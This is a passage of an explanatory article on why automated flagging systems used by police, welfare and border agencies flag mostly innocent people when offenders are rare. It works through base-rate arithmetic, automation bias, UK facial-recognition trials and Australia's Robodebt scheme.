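# Base rates and automation bias when AI systems flag people for investigation

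## What a flag is and how it can be wrong

Police forces, welfare agencies, tax offices and border authorities use software to decide whom to look at more closely. The software screens the records or faces of many people, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and picks out a few. A *flag* is any output of such a system that singles out a person, or sometimes a place, for investigation; police tend to call it an alert, a match or a hit. When offenders are rare among the people screened, even an accurate system can flag mostly innocent people. The officials who check the flags are supposed to catch the wrong ones, but they may defer to the software instead.

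### From screening to adverse action

Air passenger screening in Germany is a good example of the whole process because the government publishes counts for most of it. Airlines send booking records to a police unit, whose computers compare them with databases of wanted people and objects and with patterns of suspicious travel. The Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), the German government's answer to a parliamentary question, reports about 176.9 million passengers, with frequent flyers counted more than once. The comparison produced 247,042 flagged cases. Staff reviewed all of them and passed on 100,406, most of which concerned wanted objects. Officers at the airports then took 12,819 measures against people they had met and identified. These included targeted checks, refusals of entry and 1,556 arrests.

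The process runs from screening to a flag, human review, investigation, and sometimes an *adverse action*, which is any harmful step an authority takes against a person because of a flag, such as an arrest, a stopped payment, or a debt notice. Errors can occur at every stage. The records used in screening may be wrong or out of date, and the screening cannot flag anyone missing from them. The flag may rest on a coincidence, such as a passenger sharing a name with someone on a wanted list, an example from the European Commission's (2020) review of the EU's passenger-data law. A reviewer may confirm a wrong flag or discard a right one. Investigators may treat the flag itself as evidence and interpret everything else in light of it. An agency may also act too early, for example by stopping a family's payments on the day of the flag and investigating afterwards.

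German staff set aside about 59% of the flagged cases. According to European Commission figures for 2019, automated screening flagged 0.59% of passengers across the EU and staff passed on 0.11%, so they discarded roughly four flags in five. The confirmed results can still contain wrong flags, as Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, so the Commission is too quick to take the discards as a sign that manual review eliminates false matches. Neither set of figures covers wanted people who flew without being flagged.

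### Fixed rules, risk scores and face matches

The simplest flagging system is a *fixed rule*, a condition that a person writes and a computer applies to everyone. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and demanded welfare money back where the average did not match what they had reported. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface to its report, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

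Developers build a *trained risk score* from past cases with known outcomes, instead of writing a condition by hand. A program works out which features went together with, say, fraud, and the resulting model scores each new person. The agency chooses a *threshold*, and the system flags anyone who scores above it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments, often over small mistakes. The authority used a trained risk score to help choose which applications its officials checked.

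Predictive policing mostly applies the same technique to places. Software uses past records to estimate where crime is likely, and police patrol there. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, cites work by Lum and Isaac showing that when such software learns from arrest data, it reproduces the over-policing already in the data.

To make a *face match*, software finds a face in a picture, turns its features into a numerical template, and scores its similarity to other templates in a database, according to POST, the UK Parliament's Office of Science and Technology. Live cameras compare passers-by with a *watchlist*, a set of images of people the police want to find. Some British police systems disregard any score below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A retrospective search starts from a picture of a suspect, such as a CCTV image, and lists the most similar faces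 on file. Police in Britain and the United States have arrested innocent people after such searches. POST mentions the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

An authority has to decide what makes a flag "right" before it can count how many flags were right, and the answer differs between these systems. A face match is right if the face belongs to the person on the list, whatever that person has or hasn't done. A fraud score is right if there was fraud, and a debt rule is right if the person owed the money. Wernick and colleagues note that even the EU's Court of Justice never defined a true positive in its ruling on passenger screening.

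Not all flagging systems are artificial intelligence in the narrow sense. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding reading of the EU's AI Act, exclude software that only executes rules written by people, but count fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as AI. Robodebt falls outside this definition. The director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning (2023), an Australian research centre, said there was "no AI used at all". But the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that automated decisions are older than AI and raise many of the same concerns about error and accountability. The arithmetic of wrong flags is also the same for both kinds of system, because a one-line rule has a false positive rate just as a neural network does.

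### Right flags, wrong flags and missed cases

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 100 are offenders. A system screens everyone and flags 90% of the offenders and 1% of the innocent people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 90 (right flags) | 10 (missed cases) | 100 |
| Innocent people | 999 (wrong flags) | 98,901 (rightly left alone) | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

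Each of the usual rates is one number in this table divided by another, and most of the confusion in the field comes from dividing by the wrong number.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all people screened who really are what the system looks for | 100 of 100,000, or 0.1% |
| Detection rate | share of the people the system should find whom it does flag | 90 of 100, or 90% |
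| False positive rate | share of innocent people screened who are flagged | 999 of 99,900, or 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged people who were rightly flagged | 90 of 1,089, or about 8% |
| False discovery rate | share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged (one minus precision) | 999 of 1,089, or about 92% |

Precision follows from the first three rates. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*:

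precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here the probability that a flagged person is an offender is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 0.083. The system does well on each group separately, flagging 90% of offenders and only 1% of innocent people. But there are so many more innocent people that those flagged outnumber the flagged offenders about eleven to one.

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate have similar names but can differ widely. In 2019 London's Metropolitan Police gave the error rate of its live face recognition as 0.1%, while University of Essex researchers put it at 81%. A privacy advocate explained to the news site Verdict that the police had divided the incorrect matches by everyone whose face the cameras scanned, while the researchers had divided them by the number of matches. The second calculation gives the false discovery rate, which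 is the one that matters to a person an officer has just stopped. According to *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police* (Davies, 2019), the researchers had only 42 matches and judged 8 of them correct "with absolute confidence", so the 81% rests on few cases and includes any match they could not be sure about.

The technology's precision can vary. POST reports that 2,067 of the same force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, a precision of 99.5%.

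### The base-rate fallacy

Suppose the supplier of the invented system advertises it as 99% accurate. The claim is true: the system classifies 98,991 of the 100,000 people correctly. An official with a flag on the desk will easily take it to mean that the flagged person is 99% likely to be guilty, when the real figure is 8%. "99% accurate" describes everyone screened, including the 98,901 innocent people whom nobody was going to bother. The official needs to know about the 1,089 who were flagged. (A program that never flagged anybody would be 99.9% accurate in this population.)

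This confusion is called the *base-rate fallacy*, which means judging a case by its specific evidence while neglecting how rare the condition is in general. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* illustrates it with a blood test for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test detects every case but also wrongly gives a positive result to 1% of healthy people. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease, because testing 1,000 people produces one true positive and about ten false ones.

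A flag can still be useful. In the invented population, it raises the chance that a person is an offender from 0.1% to about 8%. That may well justify a second look at a file, but it is a poor basis for an arrest. A flag is far more likely to be right when there is already some reason for suspicion, just as a positive test means more in a patient who has symptoms. If the same software screened 1,000 people of whom 100 were offenders, it would produce 90 right flags and 9 wrong ones, a precision of 91%.

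### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Someone has to sort the 90 from the 999. *Automation bias* means following a system's wrong output, or missing something the system missed, because one relies on the system instead of checking for oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

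In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka defines a *commission error* as following an automated directive without verifying it, or in spite of other evidence, and an *omission error* as failing to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. An officer who stops a man because of an alert, without comparing the two faces, risks a commission error. A tax inspector who accepts an odd-looking return because it carries no flag risks an omission error, which is much harder to discover afterwards because no one opens a file on the return.

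Skitka tested both on 80 students at a flight simulator, some of whom had an automated aid that prompted them to act. The aid failed to prompt them on six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though their gauges contradicted the instructions and the experimenter had told them the gauges were always accurate. Yet the students with the aid got more right overall. The aid was correct 94% of the time, so relying on it was mostly sensible, unlike relying on flags with a precision of 8%. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency, a closely related failing, affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it.

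People also make the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting a system's output even when it is right. Human factors researchers speak of "disuse", and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it. With so many false alarms, a reviewer who rejected all 1,089 flags unread would be right 92% of the time, but would let go all 90 offenders the system had found.

The lower a system's precision, the more it relies on reviewers to catch its wrong flags. A reviewer's decision to set a flag aside is an *override*. At 8% precision, reviewers must override more than nine flags in ten to clear every innocent person, even though the supplier truthfully calls the system 99% accurate. If they keep all 90 right flags and override half of the wrong ones, about 500 innocent people are still investigated, and only 15% of those investigated are offenders. If they override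 nine in ten of the wrong flags, that share rises to 47%. If the system had raised only 10 wrong flags, reviewers who approved every flag would have sent just 10 innocent people to investigation.

European law relies heavily on human review of flags. It requires a person to check every automated match in passenger screening. Wernick and colleagues object that the Court of Justice trusted this check without considering how many flags would be wrong. They write that even at 99.9% accuracy, the EU would see 500,000 wrong flags a year. The AI Act, as quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), asks providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a weaker demand than making them resist it. For face matches, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that people became worse at spotting the algorithm's errors at settings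 that let more false matches through.

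## Estimating how many innocent people will be flagged

Before switching a system on, an agency can estimate how many innocent people it will flag. The agency needs to know how many people it will screen, the base rate, the detection rate and the false positive rate. A supplier or a test laboratory can provide the last two. The base rate is usually a guess, and past convictions are a poor guide to it because they leave out everyone the agency never caught. It is safer to do the calculation twice, with a low guess and a high one.

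### The sum in counts and in odds

Suppose a welfare office plans to screen 200,000 claims and thinks that between 0.5% and 2% are fraudulent. The supplier promises a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%. If 0.5% are fraudulent, the system flags 800 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims and 5,970 of the 199,000 honest ones, so its precision is 12%. If 2% are fraudulent, it flags 3,200 fraudulent claims and 5,880 honest ones, so its precision is 35%.

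Precision depends heavily on the guessed fraud rate, but the number of honest people flagged hardly changes. An office that doesn't know how much fraud there is can still plan for about 6,000 wrongly flagged claimants.

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, done as a head count. The same rule is often quicker in odds:

odds that a flagged person is rightly flagged = odds before the flag × (detection rate / false positive rate)

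Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the *likelihood ratio*, which here is 80/3, or about 27. On the low guess, the odds are 1 to 199 before the flag and 27 to 199 after it, which is a probability of 12%, as before. The office can also work backwards from the accuracy it wants. For at least half its flags to be right, it needs a likelihood ratio of at least 199, so a system that detects 80% of fraud would have to flag no more than 0.4% of honest claimants.

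The next table gives the precision of a system that detects 90% of the people it should find.

| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 47% |

Precision is close to one half when the base rate equals the false positive rate. If offenders are rarer than that, most flags are wrong.

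Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) brought the argument into computer security. It dealt with software that monitors a computer's logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a million log entries a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even if a detector caught all 20 and had a false positive rate of only 1 in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

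### London's streets and London's stations

British police forces publish enough data on live face recognition for outsiders to calculate the false alert rate from the number of false alerts. London's Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces from September 2024 to September 2025 to get the 2,077 alerts mentioned earlier, and counted 10 of them as false. That is about one false alert per 315,000 faces. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives this rate as 0.0003%.

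British Transport Police, which polices the railways, began a trial of live facial recognition at London stations in February 2026. By June it had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by the campaign group Big Brother Watch based on a report in the newspaper Metro. By the end of the first six months in July, it had scanned more than half a million faces over 18 deployments without another alert, Carter (2026) reports in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*. The force said that no alert had led to a confirmed match, in a statement quoted by Jaffer in *Londoners wary of Live Facial Recognition rollout*.

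When Cardiff hosted the Champions League final in 2017, South Wales Police's cameras produced 2,470 potential matches among 170,000 visitors, according to Statewatch's *92% false positive rate for police facial recognition system* (2018). Only 173 of those matches were correct, Fortune (2018) reported.

| | Faces | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong alerts per face | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
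| Cardiff, 2017 | 170,000 visitors | 173 | 2,297 | 1 in 74 | 93% |
| London streets, 2024–25 | 3,147,436 | 2,067 | 10 | 1 in 315,000 | 0.48% |
| London stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

Precision was very low both in Cardiff and at the stations, for opposite reasons. In Cardiff, the software correctly matched about one in every 1,000 visitors, a higher rate than on London's streets, but it also wrongly matched more than 1% of the crowd. At the stations, it made errors about as rarely as on London's streets, but it found nobody on the watchlist, so its only alert was false.

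A second Metropolitan Police trial is an even closer comparison. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that, over six months, fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned more than 470,000 people and gave one false alert, and police made more than 170 arrests. The other trial scanned about as many faces and made about as many errors, but led to no arrests. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that the force has not released its full evaluation, so outsiders cannot check the single false alert.

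The threshold doesn't explain the difference. The railway force told Jaffer that it had set "a deliberately high threshold to prioritise accuracy", but that threshold is 0.64, according to the British Transport Police answers to frequently asked questions. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) shows the same threshold on London's streets in January 2026, on days when the cameras found up to a dozen people.

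The watchlist is a better explanation. The Metropolitan Police's lists held about 16,800 people that month. Railway lists typically hold from several hundred to a few thousand, according to the British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026). But size alone can't fully explain the difference, because a list of 2,823 people produced six correct alerts among 17,331 faces in Manchester city centre on one day in December 2025, according to Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026). The railway force also restricted its list to people it was itself looking for in connection with serious offences, and used only its own custody photographs. During the deployments, its officers arrested four people wanted by other forces without help from the cameras, so there were wanted people at the stations whom the list was not designed to include.

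The base rate for a face-matching system is the share of passers-by who are on the list. A police force partly determines this rate when it draws up the list and picks the place. A force planning a deployment should estimate how many people on its list are likely to walk past. If that number is close to zero, nearly all the alerts will be wrong, however good the software is. British Transport Police has extended its face-matching trial to November 2026 and into London Underground stations.

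Other forces also divide their errors by the number of faces scanned. Police in Western Australia reported nine incorrect alerts in a five-month trial with 1,380,882 scans, an error rate of 0.00065%, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated this rate. The alerts also led to 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If those outcomes don't overlap and cover all the correct alerts, about 3% of alerts were wrong, about six times London's share. In its answers to the public, the railway force confusingly puts the Metropolitan Police's error rate at about 1 in 230,000 "recognitions", which a reader could easily take to mean alerts. Among London's alerts in 2024–25, 1 in 208 was wrong.

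### What one error, or ten, can prove

Ten errors are few enough for luck to matter. At the usual 95% confidence, London's count is compatible with a long-run rate between one wrong alert per 170,000 faces and one per 660,000, and with a false discovery rate between 0.2% and 0.9%. Those are all good results, so the uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion about the system as a whole, but it matters much more for any subgroup. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the force warned about "a very small sample size" when it discussed the ethnicity of the ten people.

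The station trial's single error gives a much less precise estimate of the false alert rate. One wrong alert in half a million faces is consistent with a true rate of one in 90,000 or one in several million. It also doesn't prove that the system's alerts are usually wrong. But the absence of right alerts is strong evidence. At the London streets' rate of about one right alert per 1,500 faces, the stations should have produced around 330, and chance can't explain a gap that large.

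A trial with no errors can mislead in the same way. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent checks, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. In November 2025 the British government tried live face recognition on ferry passengers at the port of Holyhead, for immigration enforcement. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) lists each deployment, and Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* gives the total as about 7,500 faces, two interventions and no incorrect alerts. That is enough to show that the system met its target of at most one wrong alert per 1,000 faces, but it doesn't rule out a rate of one per 2,500, which in London would have meant about 1,250 wrong alerts in the year instead of ten.

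All these counts also depend on somebody discovering the error. Four of London's ten wrongly flagged people were never stopped, so officers can recognise some false alerts without speaking to anyone. But police records also count some alerts as true even though nobody confirmed them. Nor can we tell from the number of alerts how many people on the list walked past unnoticed.

### Longer lists, more wrong matches

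Every image on the watchlist is another chance for the software to match a passer-by wrongly. The *false match rate* is the probability that the software matches two pictures of different people. For an innocent passer-by, the chance of a wrong flag is roughly

number of images on the list × false match rate

as long as the result is small. With a false match rate of one in a million, a list of 1,000 gives each passer-by a 0.1% chance of a wrong match, and a list of 10,000 gives 1%. The exact formula is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*, for a false match rate *m* and a list of *N* images. With a million images the chance is 63%. A search through a police database of 20 million would turn up about 20 wrong faces on average, whether or not the right one was there.

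London's low error rate therefore requires very few errors per comparison. If the lists in 2024–25 were as long as those of January 2026, the cameras made some 53 billion comparisons that year, and about one in five billion produced a false alert. The error rate per comparison may vary, because some algorithms adjust their scores to the size of the list, and pictures of relatives or lookalikes produce false matches far more often than pictures of strangers.

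The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, advises that the number of people scanned greatly affects the number of false alerts and that the size of the watchlist matters less. In the simple arithmetic, however, doubling either one doubles the expected number of false alerts. The railway force's policy adds that a crowded scene can itself make the software miss more people and raise more false alerts.

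Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* (2026) reports a London Assembly member's finding that nearly every watchlist is larger than the one before. In Manchester city centre, the list grew from 2,823 people on 8 December 2025 to 9,233 four days later. Other things equal, that more than triples each innocent passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged, but the number of correct alerts may rise by less. On two days with lists of under 3,000, the Manchester cameras raised 7 alerts among about 32,800 faces, and on three days with lists of around 9,000 they raised 40 among about 97,000. The police counted all of these alerts as true. With a list three times as long, the cameras therefore found about twice as many people per face scanned, though a few days' figures can't establish a general rule.

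### Moving the threshold

On average, the software gives higher scores to two pictures of the same person than to pictures of two different people, but the two ranges overlap. Wherever an agency sets the threshold, some pairs showing different people will score above it and some pairs showing the same person will score below it. Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong flags but increases the number of missed matches.

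Raising the match threshold can be a good trade. Suppose a million people pass a camera and 500 of them are on the list. At a low threshold, the system finds 450 of the 500 and wrongly flags 1,000 other people, so its precision is 31%. At a higher threshold, it finds 350 and wrongly flags 10, so its precision is 97%. The higher threshold spares 990 innocent people but misses 100 more people on the list. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who those 100 people are and can't be settled by testing.

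Police have judged at least once that a higher match threshold lost too many matches. After forces raised the threshold for searches of a national database of custody pictures, the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, according to Biometric Update's *London police facial recognition expansion casts wide net*. The National Police Chiefs' Council said officers found that "a once effective tactic returned results of limited benefit". The fall doesn't show how many of the lost matches were correct. Some would have led police to offenders, and others to innocent people who looked similar.

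A police force can measure how often its cameras miss people on a watchlist only if it knows who walked past. The British Transport Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026) describes how the force puts volunteers from its own staff on a test list and has them walk through the cameras' field of view. The share of passes that trigger an alert is an estimate of the detection rate. The estimate is probably too high, since volunteers have no reason to look away or hide their faces.

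The guidance permits far more wrong alerts than London recorded. Both the College of Policing and the railway force say that in most situations false alerts should be at most 0.1% of the people scanned. On London's streets, that limit would have allowed about 3,100 wrong alerts in the year alongside the 2,067 right ones, a precision of 40%. At the stations, it would have allowed 500 wrong alerts when there were no right ones. A limit on wrong alerts per face scanned makes sense only together with an estimate of how many right alerts to expect.

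### What laboratory tests measure

Laboratories measure the detection rate and the false positive rate under known conditions. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has tested the NEC algorithm that the British Transport Police uses, on behalf of the Metropolitan and South Wales forces. NPL examined overall accuracy and differences by race, age and sex, and recommended a setting that keeps false positives unlikely, according to the British Transport Police page on the trial. In its 2023 results, NPL found one false match per 60,000 people at a threshold of 0.6 with a watchlist of 1,000. With a watchlist of 10,000, it found one per 6,000, as expected if false matches rise in proportion to the size of the watchlist.

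The first of those rates would give over 500 wrong alerts for London's 3.1 million faces, but the police counted ten. POST gives the threshold for that year as 0.6, but the force's records for January 2026 show 0.64, and a higher threshold would explain at least part of the gap. The test crowd may also have differed from London's, and officers may not have recognised every wrong alert. An agency that uses a laboratory figure has to check that the threshold and list length match its own.

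The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test of algorithms submitted by developers. For searches of large galleries, which hold up to 12 million police photographs, NIST typically sets the threshold so that a fixed share of searches for people *not* in the gallery, such as 0.3%, return a false match. It then ranks algorithms by how many people in the gallery they miss. A top-ranked algorithm misses few people at that setting, but the setting may not suit a street camera, where wrongly flagging 0.3% of London's passers-by would produce more than 9,000 wrong alerts a year.

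An overall false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups. Research for the Home Office on the police's database searches found false positive rates of 5.5% for black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces at certain settings, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Anyone estimating wrong flags in a mixed population should therefore calculate the number for each group and add the results. The base rate depends on where the agency will use the system, so laboratory tests can't supply it.

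### Scanning private messages

The expected number of innocent people flagged is highest when a system scans an enormous volume of material for something very rare. Some email and chat companies scan private messages for images of child sexual abuse. They compare the digital fingerprints of pictures with those of known illegal images, and some also use trained software to recognise new material. American companies send reports to a national clearing house, which forwards those with a link to Germany to the Bundeskriminalamt, the federal criminal police. According to figures the German police published in 2025, they received around 205,000 such reports in 2024 and found nearly half irrelevant under German criminal law.

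That half shows how many reports about lawful material can reach the police even after several filters. It is not the software's false discovery rate, because a correctly recognised picture may be lawful in Germany, and people may have discarded some wrong flags before the reports arrived.

Trained software that looked for new material in every message would have a harder task. If a service carried a billion messages a day and one in a million were illegal, a system with a 90% detection rate would find 900 of the 1,000 illegal messages. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the British police limit for face cameras, it would also flag a million innocent messages, more than a thousand for each correct flag. For even half its flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

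### Why a second check may add little

The usual response to such numbers is to check every flag again. A second check multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, but only if its errors are *independent* of the first check's, meaning that people wrongly flagged by the first check are no more likely than other innocent people to be wrongly flagged by the second.

The system in the opening example produced 90 right flags and 999 wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer confirms 95% of right matches and, in tests with random pairs of strangers, wrongly accepts 5%. If those rates held for the flags, about 86 right and 50 wrong ones would remain, and precision would rise from 8% to 63%. But the reviewer would probably accept more than 5% of the wrong flags, because face recognition software picks out the strangers who look most like someone on the list, and those pairs are also the most likely to fool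 a person. If the reviewer accepts half of them, precision rises only to about 15%.

The railway force requires two human checks before officers approach anyone. The first compares two pictures, so it can repeat the software's mistake. In the second, an officer also sees the person, which adds some new information, but two people can look alike in person too. A name, an identity document or proof that the person was elsewhere depends much less on what the face looks like. Thames Valley Police said it had made its own visual comparison before the burglary arrest that Liberty Investigates describes, but that check did not catch the error.

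An agency can measure what its reviewers contribute by comparing the false alert rate before and after their review. British Transport Police's policy calls for both rates, one for all the software's alerts and one for the alerts that remain after the operator has dismissed those that look wrong. Anyone comparing two forces needs to know which rate each one reports.

### When mostly wrong flags are acceptable

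If a flag leads only to a quick, harmless look at a file, the people wrongly flagged may never need to know, and an agency may reasonably accept many wrong flags for each right one. At a precision of 8%, a clerk who spends ten minutes on each flag finds a real case about every two hours. If the clerk picked files at random instead, with a base rate of 0.1%, each real case would take about 167 hours to find.

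This defence holds only while the check is cheap and harmless. London's police say they spoke to six of the ten wrongly flagged people for under five minutes each, but Shaun Thompson, whom London cameras wrongly identified in February 2024, told the BBC that being stopped was "intimidating" and "aggressive". The system can also be expensive even when there is almost nothing to check. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) notes that the station trial cost about £320,000 and produced one alert, which was about the wrong person.

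## Testing whether the rule behind the flag is valid

A supplier can quote a detection rate for face-matching software because laboratories have tested it on pictures of known people. A rule that officials write themselves usually hasn't been tested this way, and it may look so reasonable that nobody asks for a test. Before an agency estimates how often a rule will go wrong, it has to ask whether what triggers the flag is evidence of wrongdoing at all. If honest people trigger the flag as often as dishonest people do, the likelihood ratio is 1, and flagged people are no more likely to be dishonest than unflagged people.

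Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of a government failing to test whether its rule was valid. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used a simple division to decide that hundreds of thousands of people owed it money. The Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times, explains how the calculation worked and why the government kept using it.

### How a year's wages became a debt

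Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so recipients had to report each fortnight's earnings to the Department of Human Services. Employers told the tax office how much they had paid each worker and over what period, but could give the period simply as the financial year. The scheme's software compared the two records. If they differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in that period. When the average was more than a recipient could earn without losing benefit, the department concluded that it had overpaid them and raised a debt.

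A hypothetical worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in all, and then loses the job. The worker claims benefit for the other half and truthfully reports earning nothing. The employer lists the whole financial year as the period of employment.

| | Real earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |

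Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. The worker was entitled to all A$600 and owes nothing. But someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would have been entitled to only A$175, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total. The scheme's 10% penalty brings the demand to about A$6,080.

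Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also miss real overpayments. Under the same invented rules, a recipient who earns A$300 every second fortnight and hides it averages A$150 a fortnight, which is too low to reduce the benefit.

The rule therefore depended on recipients having steady earnings, which the government had the data to check. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed departmental data for the Royal Commission. According to the university's ANU Reporter, almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income from work, and many people were on benefit for only part of a year. Whiteford pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

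### What changed with automation

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Each year its staff picked out about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply details of the payments. The department might raise a debt only after these steps.

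Robodebt was supposed to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year as before. It was the main part of a budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the Commission found that the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Officers no longer read the file or asked the employer before the department demanded an explanation. Recipients got a letter with an income figure and had to go online to disprove it, for periods up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

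The expansion also lowered the base rate. Staff had already worked through the most suspicious files, so they had probably found most of the overpaid money for those years. But the department assumed that the hundreds of thousands of remaining discrepancies were debts.

People who did not reply got a debt based on the average. Some had moved since they last claimed benefit, and the department was writing to their old addresses. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. People who replied could also get a debt based on the average. The department asked them to confirm their employer and their earnings for the period, and many did so because the yearly total was correct, but nobody warned them that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of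 those who had gone through the online system.

The department deducted repayments from current benefits, seized tax refunds and sent debt collectors after people who did not respond. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* describes a Melbourne mother who had agreed to a payment plan but found in 2017 that the government had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning. She could no longer afford medical care for her sick daughter. The Commission also heard of suicides connected with the scheme.

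### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Policy staff added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the plan would need new legislation, but by early March the Cabinet proposal said that it would not. The proposal left out averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) reports that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

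The scheme began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, and by Christmas newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister to say that averaging was producing false results. Ministers attacked the critics in the media. The Department of Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who thought that averaging was permissible "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case.

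The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme in early 2017 and eventually saw both opinions. Officials claimed that the department had changed the process to meet the earlier concerns, which was untrue. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during this investigation. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report concluded that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information", and ministers quoted it for years as proof that the scheme was sound. But checking that software follows its rules, such as dividing A$26,000 by 26, cannot show whether the rules are right.

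Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge their debts, repeatedly decided that an average alone could not prove a debt. Appeals can provide good data on errors, but the department corrected the individual cases as the tribunal directed, did not appeal, and kept averaging. Few outsiders knew about these decisions because the tribunal did not publish them. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had it finalised and did not act on it.

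Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The Department of Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt to zero, hoping to end the case. In September, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a consistent income over exactly the period the employer had reported. In November, the government stopped raising debts solely from tax-office data and settled with Amato, and the court declared that averaged income could not prove a debt.

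### Counting the debts and paying people back

Published figures for the scheme differ partly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 866,857 | discrepancies in the first three years of data, whether or not a debt followed |
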